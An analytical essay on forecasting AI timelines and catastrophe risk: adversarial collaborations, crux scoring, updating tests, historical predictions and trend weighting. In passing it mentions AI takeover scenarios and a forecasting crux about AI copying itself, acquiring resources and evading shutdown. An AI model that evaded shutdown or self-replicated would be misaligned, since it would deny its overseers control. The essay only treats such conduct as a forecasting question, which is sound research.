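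While forecasters wait for long-run outcomes, they can look for short-run substitutes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about 2050 take too long to score, but the easily scored questions about next year may have little to do with 2050. They suggest, among other things, choosing a cluster of short-run indicators that are each strongly linked to the long-run outcome but only weakly linked to one another, so five benchmarks that rise and fall together would make a poor cluster.

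They also propose a method called reciprocal scoring, in which one team of skilled forecasters predicts the median answer of another. Forecasts about 2050 can then be scored within days. This gives people a reason to think hard about distant questions and helps catch careless work. However, two teams can predict each other perfectly and both be wrong about 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores warily until researchers have checked them against real outcomes.

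### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other properly, so the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

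The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

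Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups kept disagreeing, because each could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. For example, the concerned group knew that sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. But the Forecasting Research Institute had selected people *because* they disagreed, so their failure to converge is weaker evidence of how persuasive the arguments are than it would be with a random group. In the discussion below the institute's summary, one of the sceptics replied that many hours of research and debate could still have exposed holes in the group's early thinking, but mostly hadn't.

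Another commenter thought the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, since AI could seize control and leave most people alive. The institute had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%, so most of the gap remained under this looser definition. Neither question covers a takeover in which few people die.

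Small movements like these are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on interviews and surveys with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The sample includes only people who finished a collaboration, so it may make the method look better than it is.

### The value of information

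The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which were questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers might change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants then made forecasts for the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues compared these cruxes by their value of information, a measure that combines how far an answer would move a forecast with how likely that answer is.

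The measure starts from entropy, a standard way of putting a number on uncertainty. For a probability *p*,

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If U is the long-run event and C the possible crux, the published figures fit the formula

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not-C))]

In words, it is the uncertainty the forecaster has now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer.

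Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Her crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these forecasts average 25%, as they must. Using base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.244 now. It would be 0.101 if the event happened and 0.264 if it didn't, so its expected value is 0.232. The value of information is therefore about 0.013, or 5% of her current uncertainty.

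This crux could cut her forecast by three quarters, but it is worth only 5% because that happens just one time in five. Otherwise, she becomes slightly more worried and slightly less certain. For comparison, the research test in the earlier two-model example would remove about 2.5% of that forecaster's uncertainty over AGI by 2040, even though passing it would raise her forecast by 13 points.

For at least half of the participants in each group, the best crux on the list had a value of information equal to 5% or more of their initial uncertainty. The group medians for any one question are lower because participants chose different cruxes. The table gives some of these medians, also as shares of initial uncertainty.

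| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
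| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may reflect loyalty to their group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, the crux doesn't help anyone find out what that evidence would be.

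The sceptics thought AI was *more* likely to solve new mathematics problems than the concerned group did, and solving them would hardly have changed either group's view of the risk. AI has since produced much new mathematics. Judging by their 2023 answers, this should not have alarmed most of these participants much, but Christiano found it extremely alarming. Some of them may well have changed their minds about its significance since.

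Near-term economic growth had no value as evidence for the typical member of either group. Many participants pointed out that US growth had been that high in earlier booms, and they saw no clear link between growth and the danger from AI. Growth of over 15% in a single year by 2070 would matter much more to the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some said such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, and others that it would prove powerful AI had arrived.

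These answers are about catastrophe, so economic data could still be useful for forecasting AI timelines. A forecaster could be unsure whether 15% growth is good or bad news about safety and still be quite sure that it means transformative AI has arrived.

### The value of discrimination

A question can be very informative to two people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before. To find questions that would reduce disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer.

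They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so that the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts for more than the difference between 15% and 16%. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the published percentages fit

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

value of discrimination = D now − [q × D if C happens + (1 − q) × D if it doesn't]

Here *q* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated by converting both to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. A positive value means the two people should end up closer together.

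The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
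| Forecast if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Resolving the crux would therefore narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point on average. On the logarithmic scale, it would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

Blake's view would barely change whether or not evaluators find these abilities. Blake and Yael would end up closer mainly if years passed without the finding and Yael became a little less worried. If evaluators did find the abilities, the two forecasters' views would move further apart.

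The small expected convergence also depends on whose probability for the finding is right. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, but with Yael's 31.5% it stays at 22.7, so Yael has no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer.

Other questions would probably widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates. Otherwise, Riley would raise it to about 34%. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate in either case. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, the expected disagreement grows by about 10%.

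Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found no stronger cruxes. A lot can happen between 2030 and 2100. The sceptics also had little room to move, since someone who gives a probability of 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The researchers may have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close 40%, though many of the cruxes in the study overlap.

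### Agreeing about next year

Yael's case follows from the rule that a forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her forecast on average. If two forecasters agree on how likely a result is, they also can't expect it to change the difference between their forecasts on average. The result may bring them closer together, but the opposite result must then move them far enough apart to keep the average difference the same.

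Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Lifland sees high scores on long software tasks as a step towards AI that can do AI research, which would then speed up everything else. Erdil gives these scores much less weight because he thinks jobs require many abilities that benchmarks leave out. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he also doubts that automating research would by itself set off explosive progress, because researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments.

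Suppose two forecasters disagree in this way, but both give an 80% chance that AI will pass a demanding set of software benchmarks next year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| AGI by 2035 | Benchmarks are a good proxy | Benchmarks are a poor proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| AI passes (80% likely) | 70% | 22% | 48 points |
| AI fails (20% likely) | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

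The most likely result widens the gap and the unlikely one nearly closes it, so that on average the gap stays at 40 points. Optimists and pessimists can therefore end up further apart after a year in which AI does about as well as everyone expected, even if neither reasoned badly. A similar problem arose in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts often agreed about short-run AI developments but gave very different forecasts for extinction.

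To make progress, the two sides need short-run questions on which they give different probabilities. If each side is confident in a different answer, at least one of them will be surprised. For Lifland and Erdil, AI's progress on messy work that no company has trained it to do might be a better subject for these questions than next year's benchmark scores.

People who disagree about what benchmarks represent could also test that directly. They could choose some real jobs now, agree on what would count as doing them, and see whether the models with the best benchmark scores can do them. Failures would be evidence against the benchmarks as well as the models. This takes more work than reading a leaderboard, but the forecasters would predict different results in advance.

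### What happens after automation

Other forecasters agree that AI will probably outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 but disagree about when it will displace them as the main force shaping the future. In the adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When asked when AI would displace humans, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

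The sceptics' reasons for the 405-year difference were that the remaining few per cent of tasks might be important, that robots would lag far behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI without deploying it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The two groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned), but the sceptics expected it to take much longer.

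The participants in the 2022 tournament were divided over economic growth in a similar way. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI meaning roughly that cheap AI could fully replace human labour. They gave only 3.8% to the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year by then. The AI experts gave 20% and 15%. If such growth would come only with AGI, the superforecasters thought AGI would lead to it less than a third of the time and the experts thought about three quarters of the time. (The figures are medians of separate answers, so the fractions are rough.)

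In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked more closely at where the two sides disagree. They asked eight experts with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, with two years of progress before 2029 matching the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

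The forecasters then answered again, assuming that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Assuming that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, had no such effect because many participants already expected it.

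This convergence is much larger than the 5% from the best crux in the adversarial collaboration, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 5% is an average over both possible answers, while the pilot's figure applies only if AI succeeds. If AI can't handle such projects by the end of 2027, the superforecasters should drop below 8% and the experts should stay at about 20%, so the gap would grow. The week-long tasks and the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic reported in November 2026 both fall short of the pilot's conditions.

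The month-long projects also did nothing to settle what faster research would lead to. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but they remained far apart. The experts mostly took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

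The study had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study. But the pattern matches the disagreement between Patel and the economists over growth. These forecasters could agree that AI had taken over research and still have to wait for the next few years' energy figures to find out who was right about the consequences.

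## What goes wrong when forecasters ignore short-run data, or follow it too closely?

Waiting for evidence helps forecasters only if they then change their minds by about the right amount. Some explain away every result that conflicts with their long-run forecasts, so those forecasts are never tested. Others revise their forecasts each time a company releases a model.

### How experts defended failed predictions

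In the late 1980s Philip Tetlock asked experts for predictions about world politics, then questioned them again once the outcomes were known. Most of those who had been wrong had hardly changed their views. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian over the next five years. After the party lost power, they tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Experts who had been more confident were more likely to defend their predictions, and those who defended them strongly tended to stay just as confident.

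Tetlock counted five defences. Forecasters on either side of the AI debate could use any of them, as these examples show:

| Defence | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | I assumed that nobody would slow AI down | I meant a test of real understanding, and this wasn't one |
| Something unexpected got in the way | A chip shortage held the companies back | Nobody could have foreseen reasoning models |
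| It almost happened | Agents nearly joined the workforce in 2025, because programmers began relying on them that December | Progress nearly stalled in 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people |
| The timing was off | AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, a year after Amodei's date | The slowdown is still coming |
| Nobody can predict such things anyway | 2027 was only the date in a story | Technology is full of surprises, so this one proves nothing |

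Any of these excuses can be true, and Tetlock did not treat them all as bias. Lifland and colleagues said in advance that their forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would be a fair excuse if the forecast turned out wrong. The excuse would be much weaker if they had first mentioned that assumption in 2028.

"The timing was off" is the hardest defence to refute, because a forecaster can use it again every year. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Pessimists do this too, and according to Wiblin, people have predicted since 2022, for various reasons, that AI progress was about to stall, but it never has.

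A later date can also be an honest correction, if the forecaster identifies the mistake behind the earlier date and fixes it. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, reports that *AI 2027* pushed its timelines out by one to two years after its first round of modelling, which had left out the fact that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. The team named this mistake and changed the model, and during 2026 they brought their dates forward again.

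Pessimists, too, tend to change the test once a machine has passed it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he now realised that chess didn't require thought. He was surely right, since Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. But he had also learned that he was bad at telling which tasks need general intelligence, and that should have made him less sure about the next task he chose.

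In May, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture about distances. This might show that AI can have ideas of its own, but Wiblin didn't change his timeline. He explained that the model had worked through the possible approaches one by one, and that few mathematicians had looked for a disproof because they believed the conjecture. He may not just be raising his standard after the fact, because he also said he would change his mind if AI had sudden insights that recast a whole problem, as people occasionally do. Companies don't train models directly for such insights, so he thinks the ability might carry over to AI research.

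Well-known sceptics have also shortened their forecasts. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. 80,000 Hours, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner, reports that both now say it is about ten years away.

### Always twenty years away

An old joke says that AI is always twenty years away. A forecaster who picks such a date can claim that her work matters, and she will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tested the idea on 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would fall in any ten-year band. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that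 experts prefer such dates.

They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Two further findings made the experts look bad, though both later came into doubt. Non-experts had chosen similar dates, with 13 of 33 in the same range, and the 15 predictions that had already failed were much like the rest.

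Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions and counted those that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. After the correction, predictions still clustered in that range, but experts and non-experts no longer looked alike.

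AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that a resemblance between failed predictions and the full set of predictions doesn't show that everyone was repeating the same mistake. By 2012, a forecast made in 1990 could have failed if it named 2000, but not if it named 2050, so failed predictions should be mostly short-range. If they looked like the full set anyway, later forecasters must have been making fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones had.

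The joke fits the data since about 1980 fairly well. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. Six predictions from before 1980 probably put it closer. One of the best-known early misses is Herbert Simon's 1965 claim, listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But such claims may not represent what most researchers thought. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions in that period, and most of them seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

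Even a predicted date that stays twenty years away doesn't prove bias. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. Her median is 20 years away in 1990, in 2010 and in 2030. Her certainty is suspicious, though, because forty years without AGI should have made her wonder if 3.4% was too high. The collection also consists mostly of different people's predictions, so it can't show whether any one person kept moving a date.

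### The reversal of 2025–26

Some forecasters protected their views, but others changed theirs twice in little more than a year. In early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, short timelines spread through the AI industry. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years.

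By autumn, people had become more pessimistic about AI. Models' reasoning skills weren't carrying over to messier work, and the public had decided GPT-5 was a flop. Analysts also worried about how much computing power the models needed. 80,000 Hours attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to the extra time they had to think about each question, and there weren't enough chips to repeat that increase. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work.

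Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote, as Wiblin quotes him, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin was then finishing his explanation of why timelines had lengthened, which he recorded on 29 January 2026. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day. 80,000 Hours had to add an update to the written version saying that timelines were suddenly very short again, and Wiblin has since called the piece possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

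Epoch AI's index stayed close to its trend throughout. GPT-5 was in the middle of the range the trend implied, and Wiblin says that even on the most pessimistic reading, AI was advancing in late 2025 as fast as it ever had.

Karpathy's two statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between them. He could have been right about both the agents he tried in October and the ones he tried in December, but he was wrong to forecast that the change would take a decade.

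80,000 Hours suggests that models may have crossed a threshold of usefulness. Even if capability rises steadily, adoption can jump once the tools become worth using, and people may mistake the jump for faster technical progress. A forecaster who accepted this explanation in February would have changed her forecasts of revenue and adoption a lot, but her estimate of the pace of AI research only a little. In the same update, 80,000 Hours warned that the gloom in October had probably been excessive and that the new excitement probably was too.

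Wiblin's own forecast changed less than the mood did. In January he said he would be shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, that 2028 was imaginable, and that 2029 or 2030 began to seem plausible. By July he had moved each of these dates forward by about a year.

Wiblin overreacted to one piece of evidence. In January he argued that long thinking times were making AI so expensive that it might soon cost more than hiring a person. Redwood Research then analysed METR's tasks and found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Wiblin took back much of his update, but noted that this too was only one analysis of one benchmark.

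### A test for changing one's mind too much

A forecaster can overreact without anyone knowing what the correct forecast was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that needs only her past probabilities for an event, such as AGI by the end of 2035. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

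uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule, her movement over any period should on average equal the amount by which her uncertainty falls. The reason is that when she goes from a probability of p to one of q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

She already knows p, and she can't expect q to be higher or lower than p, so the right-hand side averages zero. If it is usually positive, her probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, which means she keeps becoming too sure and then retreating.

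Here are two invented forecasters who update every quarter:

| | Jumpy forecaster | Steady forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| After 1 quarter | 60% | 44% |
| After 2 quarters | 35% | 41% |
| After 3 quarters | 25% | 38% |
| After 4 quarters | 55% | 42% |
| After 5 quarters | 45% | 45% |
| Movement | 0.2125 | 0.0059 |
| Fall in uncertainty | −0.0075 | −0.0075 |

Both forecasters end at 45%, very slightly less certain than when they began. The steady one has hardly moved, as fits a forecaster who has learned hardly anything. The jumpy one has moved 36 times as much. Her uncertainty at the start was 0.24, so she should have expected that much movement before the question was settled. She has already moved nearly that much, and at 45% she should expect another 0.25.

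Five quarters are too few to show that her updating is unsound, though her result looks bad. The equality holds only on average, and a sound forecaster will sometimes meet a run of real surprises. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for someone who starts at 50%, movement above 2.69 in a single series is enough to reject sound updating with 95% confidence. Their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. At her rate, the jumpy forecaster would need about eight years to reach 1.31 and sixteen to reach 2.69.

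The test is even worse at detecting stubbornness. If a forecaster makes only small changes to a forecast, that can't prove she is ignoring evidence, because there may have been little evidence to respond to. Showing that she is stubborn would require many of her forecasts, and a pattern of her becoming very sure without having changed her estimates much.

The test works much better with many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed some very fast price changes. People who forecast AI would be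 harder to test, because the same news moves most of their forecasts at once.

People can also make both mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news sees weak evidence nearly every week, such as a new model, a benchmark score or a viral demonstration. If she reacts like the people in these studies, she will change her forecast too much in an ordinary month and too little in the rare month when strong evidence appears.

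### The Metaculus dates

At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected "strong AGI" in July 2031, and by the following January they expected it in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A 28-month shift in about a year seems large, particularly given that the mood reversed within weeks.

Part of that move came from a year passing without AGI. If the forecasters had given AGI the same chance of arriving each year, assuming it hadn't already arrived, that alone would have pushed their median back by 12 months, to July 2032. The other 16 months would then reflect everything else they learned in 2025.

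Nobody can tell from the dates whether 16 months was too much. If the forecasters had put nearly all their probability between 2030 and 2033, a median of November 2033 would mean that they had abandoned almost their entire forecast. If the middle half of their probability had run from 2028 to 2045, the same move would be a modest adjustment. Augenblick and Rabin prove a general version of this for forecasts of an expected value. Any sequence of such forecasts, however wild, could be quite normal for a sound forecaster if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. A probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a date doesn't. (Metaculus also reports medians, which aren't expected values, so even the version of the test that uses the forecast's variance wouldn't strictly apply.)

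The remedy is to record the probability of a fixed event over time. If someone had noted the Metaculus crowd's probability of AGI by 2029 every month since January 2025, they could add up the movement in that probability and compare it with the reduction in uncertainty. The record would still be only one series, from a crowd whose members change.

### What each mistake costs

For a planner, the damage from either mistake depends on how sure she must be before she acts. Suppose preparing for AGI would cost a government 1 unit and prevent 20 units of harm if AGI arrived by 2035. Preparing would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The jumpy forecaster's probability swings between 25% and 60%, so she would recommend preparing every quarter, and her swings would do no harm. A stubborn forecaster who stayed at 2% would never recommend it. If the evidence supported 40%, following her advice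 would leave the government 7 units worse off on average than preparing.

A medical student might instead plan to quit her training if AGI by 2035 becomes more likely than not. She would quit and return twice within five quarters if she followed the jumpy forecaster, but would stay if she followed the steady one.

The student can avoid this without faking a steadier forecast by making her plan slower to change than the forecast. For example, she could leave medical school only if the forecast rises above 65% and return only if it falls below 35%. The jumpy forecaster's estimate never goes above 60%, so the student would stay in medical school while still reading an honest estimate every quarter.

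When preparations are cheap but slow, ignoring short-run data usually does more harm than overreacting to it. Wiblin points out that even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036, that leaves very little time to absorb such a shock. If a measure takes ten years, a planner whose forecast moves between 2028 and 2036 should start now in either case, but one who is fixed on 2060 will wait. The planner who waits may also discover her mistake too late to correct it, while someone who overreacts often finds out within months. But overreaction can also do harm later, because officials who have cancelled two emergency programmes may not listen to a third warning.

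### Writing it down in advance

Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, but almost nobody gets that feedback on an AGI forecast. They suggest breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions. For example, a forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 can predict what AI will do by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2028, and give each prediction a probability.

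She should also write down how each result would change her forecast. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to run a small shop at a profit by the end of 2028. If success would raise her forecast to 46%, failure has to lower it to 26%, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal her current 40%. Many people would readily write down the rise but find they don't believe the fall, in which case they should make the rise smaller too.

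In the same note, the forecaster can say in advance which defences she will accept. She can say that a government pause would void the prediction but a chip shortage wouldn't, and that she won't count "almost profitable" as profitable. A pessimist can name a test for AI and say what she would conclude if AI passed it. She may still decide later that it was a bad test, but readers can then see that she changed it.

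Imagining other outcomes helps too, up to a point. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to think of ways the Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended differently, and the experts became less convinced that it had to end peacefully. But people find detailed stories too believable, and some experts gave the separate scenarios more probability than made sense. A vivid account of AGI arriving in 2027 can mislead a reader in the same way.

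To avoid overreacting to weekly news, a forecaster can revise on fixed dates and consider three months of evidence together. A launch that seemed like a huge advance on the day may turn out to have been on trend. She should still revise immediately for results she listed beforehand as important, so that the schedule doesn't become another excuse for ignoring them.

Bets add a cost to being wrong. But someone who expects AGI to end civilisation, or to make everyone rich, has little use for winnings paid afterwards, so bets on AGI usually pay that person up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030.

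The same method works for AGI. Suppose an optimist gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 60% chance and a pessimist gives it 20%. The pessimist pays the optimist $100 now, and the optimist repays an agreed sum if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Ignoring interest, the optimist expects to profit if the repayment is less than $250, and the pessimist expects to profit if it is more than $125. At 5% interest over nine years, those limits rise to about $388 and $194. Both expect to profit from any repayment between the limits. They also have to agree on what counts as AGI and who will judge it, which may take longer than agreeing on the sum.

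## How do working forecasters combine trends, base rates and models?

It makes sense for forecasters to rely on trends for short forecasts and move towards base rates, the frequencies of outcomes in comparable past cases, as forecasts get longer. Extending a trend usually works fairly well for a year but badly for fourteen. A base rate is a vague guide to next year, but may be hardly any vaguer for fourteen years ahead.

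### Weights that depend on distance

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the growth of a measure of AI use that has been doubling every year. Similar measures for earlier technologies grew by 40% a year. In natural-log units, she expects the trend forecast to be off by 0.2 (a factor of about 1.2) after one year, 0.4 after two years, and so on. She expects the base-rate forecast to be off by 1.0 (a factor of 2.7) however far ahead she looks.

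A standard method, inverse-variance weighting, gives each forecast a weight proportional to one divided by its squared error. After t years, the trend's weight is

w = [1 / (0.2t)²] / [1 / (0.2t)² + 1 / 1.0²] = 1 / (1 + 0.04t²)

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the two forecasts' logarithms:

| Years ahead | Weight on the trend | Growth from the trend | Growth from the base rate | Combined |
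|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 50% | 32 times | 5.4 times | 13 times |
| 10 | 20% | 1,024 times | 29 times | 59 times |

Damping a trend, as Gardner and McKenzie did, has a similar effect but doesn't require a base rate.

These weights depend heavily on how fast the trend's error grows. If it grew by 0.1 a year instead of 0.2, the trend would still get half the weight after ten years. Assuming steady growth in the error makes sense when the forecaster may have the wrong growth rate, because that mistake accumulates each year. If she has the rate right and the only errors come from random yearly shocks, the error grows with the square root of time, and the trend still gets 71% of the weight at ten years.

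The method also assumes that neither forecast is biased and, more importantly, that their errors are independent. The errors may well be correlated, because a war over Taiwan or a long pause in AI development would probably make both forecasts too high. If the correlation were 0.5, the best weight for the trend at ten years would be zero instead of 20%, because the trend would add no information that the base rate lacked.

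At five years, equal weights would still be best, but assuming independence would make the forecaster too confident. She would expect the combined forecast to be out by 0.71, when the true figure would be 0.87. Her 80% ranges would contain the right answer only about 70% of the time.

For a forecast one year ahead, the base rate hardly matters, but the forecaster still has to choose a trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because the recent trend might be faster. Doubling every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have given about 17 hours, and doubling every four months about 46. On a log scale, her forecast amounts to giving the faster trend about a third of the weight. Less than two months later, she decided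 that this was too little weight.

### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project forecasts with a model that simulates AI research and uses trends to set some of the inputs, rather than averaging a trend with a base rate. The model measures AI capability in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Lifland and colleagues now make this estimate in three ways, each based on a different short-run indicator.

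The original anchor was METR's time horizon. The forecaster decides how long a task an automated coder should be able to complete, and the model calculates how much effective compute AI would need to reach that length. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows the right length, or even whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about how much the horizon's doublings will speed up, and it is unclear how the horizon relates to real work. Naam reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

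Their preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1. In a simplified version, if U is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of U − 1 and A is the uplift from an automated coder, then

time until automated coder = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

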